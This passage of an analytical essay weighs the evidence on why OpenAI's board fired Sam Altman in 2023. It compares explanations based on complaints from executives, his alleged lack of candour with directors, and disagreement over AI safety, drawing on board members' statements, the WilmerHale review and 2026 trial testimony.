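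The number of people who complained is also weak evidence against Altman. The sceptical essay on Toner's interview suggests that a journalist could probably find five or more employees at almost any large American company who would say anonymously that their chief executive scared them. If so, the existence of some complaints at OpenAI proves little. But these complaints probably came from the chief scientist and the chief technology officer, who worked with Altman directly and later repeated much of their criticism under oath.

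OpenAI's best argument is that its senior leaders unanimously asked for Altman's return. Their request carries more weight than the other signatures because they knew him well. But the argument is weakened by Murati, who joined that request and also said under oath that Altman had undermined her and set her colleagues against each other.

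## Did the complaints cause the firing, or was it a dispute about AI safety?

The directors could have believed the complaints but fired Altman for another reason, just as employees could believe them and still want him back. Insiders and commentators have offered three explanations for the firing: that Altman treated his executives badly, that he misled the board, and that the directors disagreed with him about how to develop AI safely.

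Each explanation would leave different evidence. If the board fired Altman over his treatment of executives, the directors should have moved against him only after executives complained to them. If the reason was his lack of candour, directors should be able to describe times when he told them something false or hid something important, preferably before autumn 2023. If it was a dispute about safety, the dispute should have been about something specific, such as a model the directors wanted to hold back or research they wanted to slow down.

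### Why people first suspected safety

The board's announcement accused Altman of lacking candour but gave no example, so outsiders had to guess why he was fired. Much of what they knew about the directors suggested a dispute about AI safety. The board's main job was to see that OpenAI developed AI safely. Toner worked on AI policy and had ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and has many members who fear advanced AI. Sutskever had formed a team in July to keep future "super intelligent" systems under control, and in October he lost some responsibilities amid friction with Altman and Brockman, Bloomberg News reported.

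Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, publicly blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Robison (2023) quoted him in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* and wrote that caution about AGI "appeared to be at the core of the clash", although Toner denied this in the same article. Others speculated that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors, but Toner rejected that too.

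These facts show what the directors cared about, but not why they fired Altman. A director who worries about AI can still fire a chief executive for lying. Sutskever's reduced role is also ambiguous evidence, because losing responsibilities could have given him a personal grievance.

In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi argues that Altman's allies spread the story that the firing was about AI safety to discredit the board. Khosla's comment fits that theory. But thezvi has long sided with the directors, and a reporter with no stake in the dispute could have guessed from the directors' biographies that safety was the reason.

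### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner's research centre, CSET, published a paper she had co-authored on "costly signals", which are statements or actions that people have reason to believe because backing down would harm the sender. Two of its three case studies were about governments and armed forces. In the third, on how companies develop and release large language models, Toner and her co-authors gave Anthropic credit for delaying its chatbot, Claude. Toner said Altman was enraged that the paper compared Anthropic favourably with OpenAI (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

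Altman complained about the paper, and Toner then emailed the other directors to tell them about it and offer to answer questions. Altman was concerned partly because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and regulators who saw a director criticising the company might suspect deeper problems. This was a reasonable worry, and many chief executives would have been annoyed to learn of such a paper after it was published.

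The trouble came when Altman misrepresented directors' views to one another, according to several people who spoke to Bloomberg News. They said he suggested that others agreed with him that Toner should resign. One of them said Altman had told some directors that McCauley had said, "Helen's obviously got to go." McCauley disputed this. Sutskever was one of the people Altman told, according to thezvi's summary of a later Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey.

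Control of the board was also at stake. Without Toner, the three insiders would have outnumbered the outside directors by three to two.

During the talks about his return, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views, people familiar with the situation told Bloomberg. The directors were wary because an apology for one incident might make that incident look like the only reason for the firing, and they thought there were deeper problems. Altman also wanted a statement absolving him of wrongdoing, which they refused to give. OpenAI said Altman remembered his conversations with directors very differently.

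That statement is hard to reconcile with the offer. If Altman was ready to apologise for misrepresenting people, he presumably accepted that he had done something like that. But people also apologise to end a fight, and only unnamed sources have described the offer.

The paper was partly about safety, but the directors' grievance was about what Altman told them afterwards, so the episode is much better evidence for the candour explanation than for the safety one. The directors also didn't need a complainant to tell them about it, since they could compare what Altman had said with what McCauley remembered. Toner said the board was "already talking pretty seriously" about whether to fire Altman when the episode happened, so it did not start that discussion.

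### The directors' own reasons

In December 2023 Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the firing was about a lack of trust and not AI safety, Robison reported. Toner also wrote on X that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". By then investors were portraying the directors as zealots, so she had a reason to deny that safety was the motive. But her explanation matches the board's original announcement, which came before the criticism.

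On the podcast in May 2024, she gave the example that the board had learned about ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had on multiple occasions given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly tell how well these were working. Hetzner quotes her as saying that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation, but that all four directors eventually concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

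thezvi lists more specific incidents from Hagey's article:

- Altman told the directors that OpenAI's internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner found that it had approved only one.
- Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors.
- Altman did not tell the directors that he personally owned OpenAI's investment fund, an arrangement he described as temporary and made for tax reasons.

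The safety approvals are the strongest of these examples, because Altman made a definite statement and a director checked it. The other two are omissions, and a chief executive can forget to mention something or think it too minor for the board.

Toner testified in 2026 that there was "no one single cause" for the firing, but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. In a fuller quotation relayed by Slashdot, she also cited concerns that two members of his inner management team had raised about his management practices. McCauley similarly listed resistance to oversight, lies, and the concerns of senior leaders, according to Piedmont Exedra, and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

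The two women agree closely, but they are not independent witnesses. They had said in a joint statement in March 2024, quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024), that they told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

Sutskever's motives may have been more personal. By Hagey's account, as thezvi relays it, he started looking to replace Altman after Altman promised both him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct OpenAI's research. His complaint was about Altman's candour, how Altman treated him, and who would be in charge.

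### OpenAI's account and the WilmerHale review

OpenAI's explanation has changed little since the day after the firing, when its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the cause was "a breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board. Later that year Altman declined to give Bloomberg News details, saying only that communicating well with directors was very important. Neither Lightcap nor Altman said who was at fault for the breakdown.

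WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman led to the firing. It also found that the directors had not been acting on worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe or secure, how fast the company was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.

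WilmerHale's findings favoured the old directors in some respects and Altman in others. It concluded that the directors' public statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", and that they had acted within their broad discretion. Taylor told reporters that the review also found they had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). But WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had rushed, had not made a full inquiry, and had given him no chance to answer their concerns.

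The review is fairly strong evidence against the safety explanation. It supports the candour explanation, because candour was the reason the board gave in its statement. WilmerHale also found that the directors believed firing Altman would "mitigate internal management challenges", which most likely refers to trouble among his executives and may include the complaints.

But the summary contains no finding on whether Altman lied to the directors or mistreated anyone. A board can accurately describe its reasons and still be mistaken about the facts. The finding that his conduct did not mandate removal also leaves open whether the board had good grounds to fire him, since a board can have good grounds without being obliged to act.

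There may be no fuller document on the inquiry than OpenAI's summary. OODA Loop reported that the lawyers had submitted a report that OpenAI did not publish. But according to Tech Brew, the New Yorker found in 2026 that the inquiry never produced a written report. OpenAI's summary mentions only briefings, which fits the New Yorker's version.

If that version is right, the public record of the review contains only what the committee overseeing it chose to release. Its members were Taylor and Summers, as Altman and Taylor had announced, and both had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. Altman later testified that one of his conditions for returning was a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Taylor and Summers had an obvious interest in a stable company and a settled chief executive, though none of this shows that they shaped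 the findings.

### The exchange in The Economist

In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that OpenAI's history showed why AI companies cannot regulate themselves. They accused Altman of working against the board's oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*.

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine. They cited WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not prompted the firing and called Altman "highly forthcoming", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). In response to the complaint about ChatGPT, they wrote that the model behind it had been available for eight months and that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project whose success nobody could have foreseen.

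The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus thought this reply missed the point. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, he pointed out that the old board had never claimed to be acting on an immediate safety problem. It had said that Altman was not candid, which Taylor and Summers did not discuss. Marcus also noted that the earlier model was a tool for programmers, whereas ChatGPT was a consumer product that the directors should have known was coming.

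Marcus is right about the main charge. Altman should probably have told the board about ChatGPT, but if OpenAI's leaders expected a minor research release, his silence is poor evidence that he meant to deceive anyone. Altman's actions probably helped cause the breakdown in trust, but Marcus goes too far when he says readers can "safely conclude" this from the WilmerHale summary, which doesn't assign blame.

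Taylor and Summers could judge Altman's candour first-hand, from about six months of working with him. But this was just after the previous board had fired him for lacking candour, when he had good reason to be careful.

### Altman's testimony and the charge of a coup

Altman gave his fullest answers on 12 May 2026, when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, cross-examined him. He said there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026). He also denied fostering a toxic culture of lying. When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he typically did but had told the occasional lie.

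Altman also questioned the board's stated reason, his alleged lack of candour. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I do have doubts that was the full reason," and reports that he added that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning. In the article, he doesn't say what the rest of the reason was. Toner agrees with him in one sense, since she gave several reasons herself. The invitation could suggest that the directors did not believe their own accusation, but Brockman had already quit in protest by then, which gave them another reason to reconsider.

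Altman's allies called the firing a coup, and some reporters adopted the word. It fits how the directors acted, since they planned in secret and Sutskever had waited for a board less friendly to Altman. But a coup is normally an illegitimate seizure of power. The board had the authority to dismiss its chief executive, WilmerHale found that it had stayed within its discretion, and none of the four directors took Altman's job. Calling the firing a coup also doesn't settle the motive, because people can plot in secret against someone who really has misled them.

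### How much the complaints counted

The three explanations overlap a good deal. If a chief executive tells directors that a safety panel has approved three features when it has approved one, he has misled the board and left it less able to judge whether the company is being careful. Murati's testimony that Altman misreported the lawyers' view on a safety review also concerns both honesty and safety, and she was an executive describing how he treated her.

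David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar point at the trial as a paid expert for Musk. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. His answer was about a hypothetical, but his reasoning applies to any board with a duty to oversee safety.

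This also resolves most of the apparent conflict between Toner and WilmerHale. The directors could believe that OpenAI's current products were safe and still refuse to rely on Altman after he gave them wrong information about safety checks. McCauley testified that they doubted their oversight at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Safety was therefore part of why candour mattered so much to them. The evidence counts against the narrower claim that they fired Altman because they wanted OpenAI to slow down or objected to a particular model.

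The role of the complaints is harder to judge. By Toner's account, the directors had put up with misleading or missing information for years. Their own experience had made them distrust Altman but had not led them to fire him. In autumn 2023 executives came forward with documents, and at about the same time Altman tried to remove Toner. Either could have persuaded the directors to fire him, and because both happened mostly in October, nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

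The complaints probably mattered in two ways. First, they showed the outside directors that people who worked with Altman every day also distrusted him, which made his innocent explanations harder to accept. Second, one of the two complainants was probably Sutskever, and the three outside directors needed his vote to outnumber Altman and Brockman. Sutskever had his own reasons for wanting Altman gone, but much of the case he gave the other directors came from Murati.

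The dishonesty described in the complaints probably mattered more than the abuse. When Toner and McCauley listed their reasons for the firing, both put honesty and resistance to oversight ahead of the executives' concerns. If the executives had described a harsh boss who always told the board the truth, the directors might have ordered an inquiry or hired him a coach. If the executives had said nothing, the directors would still have distrusted Altman, but they might well have kept him longer.
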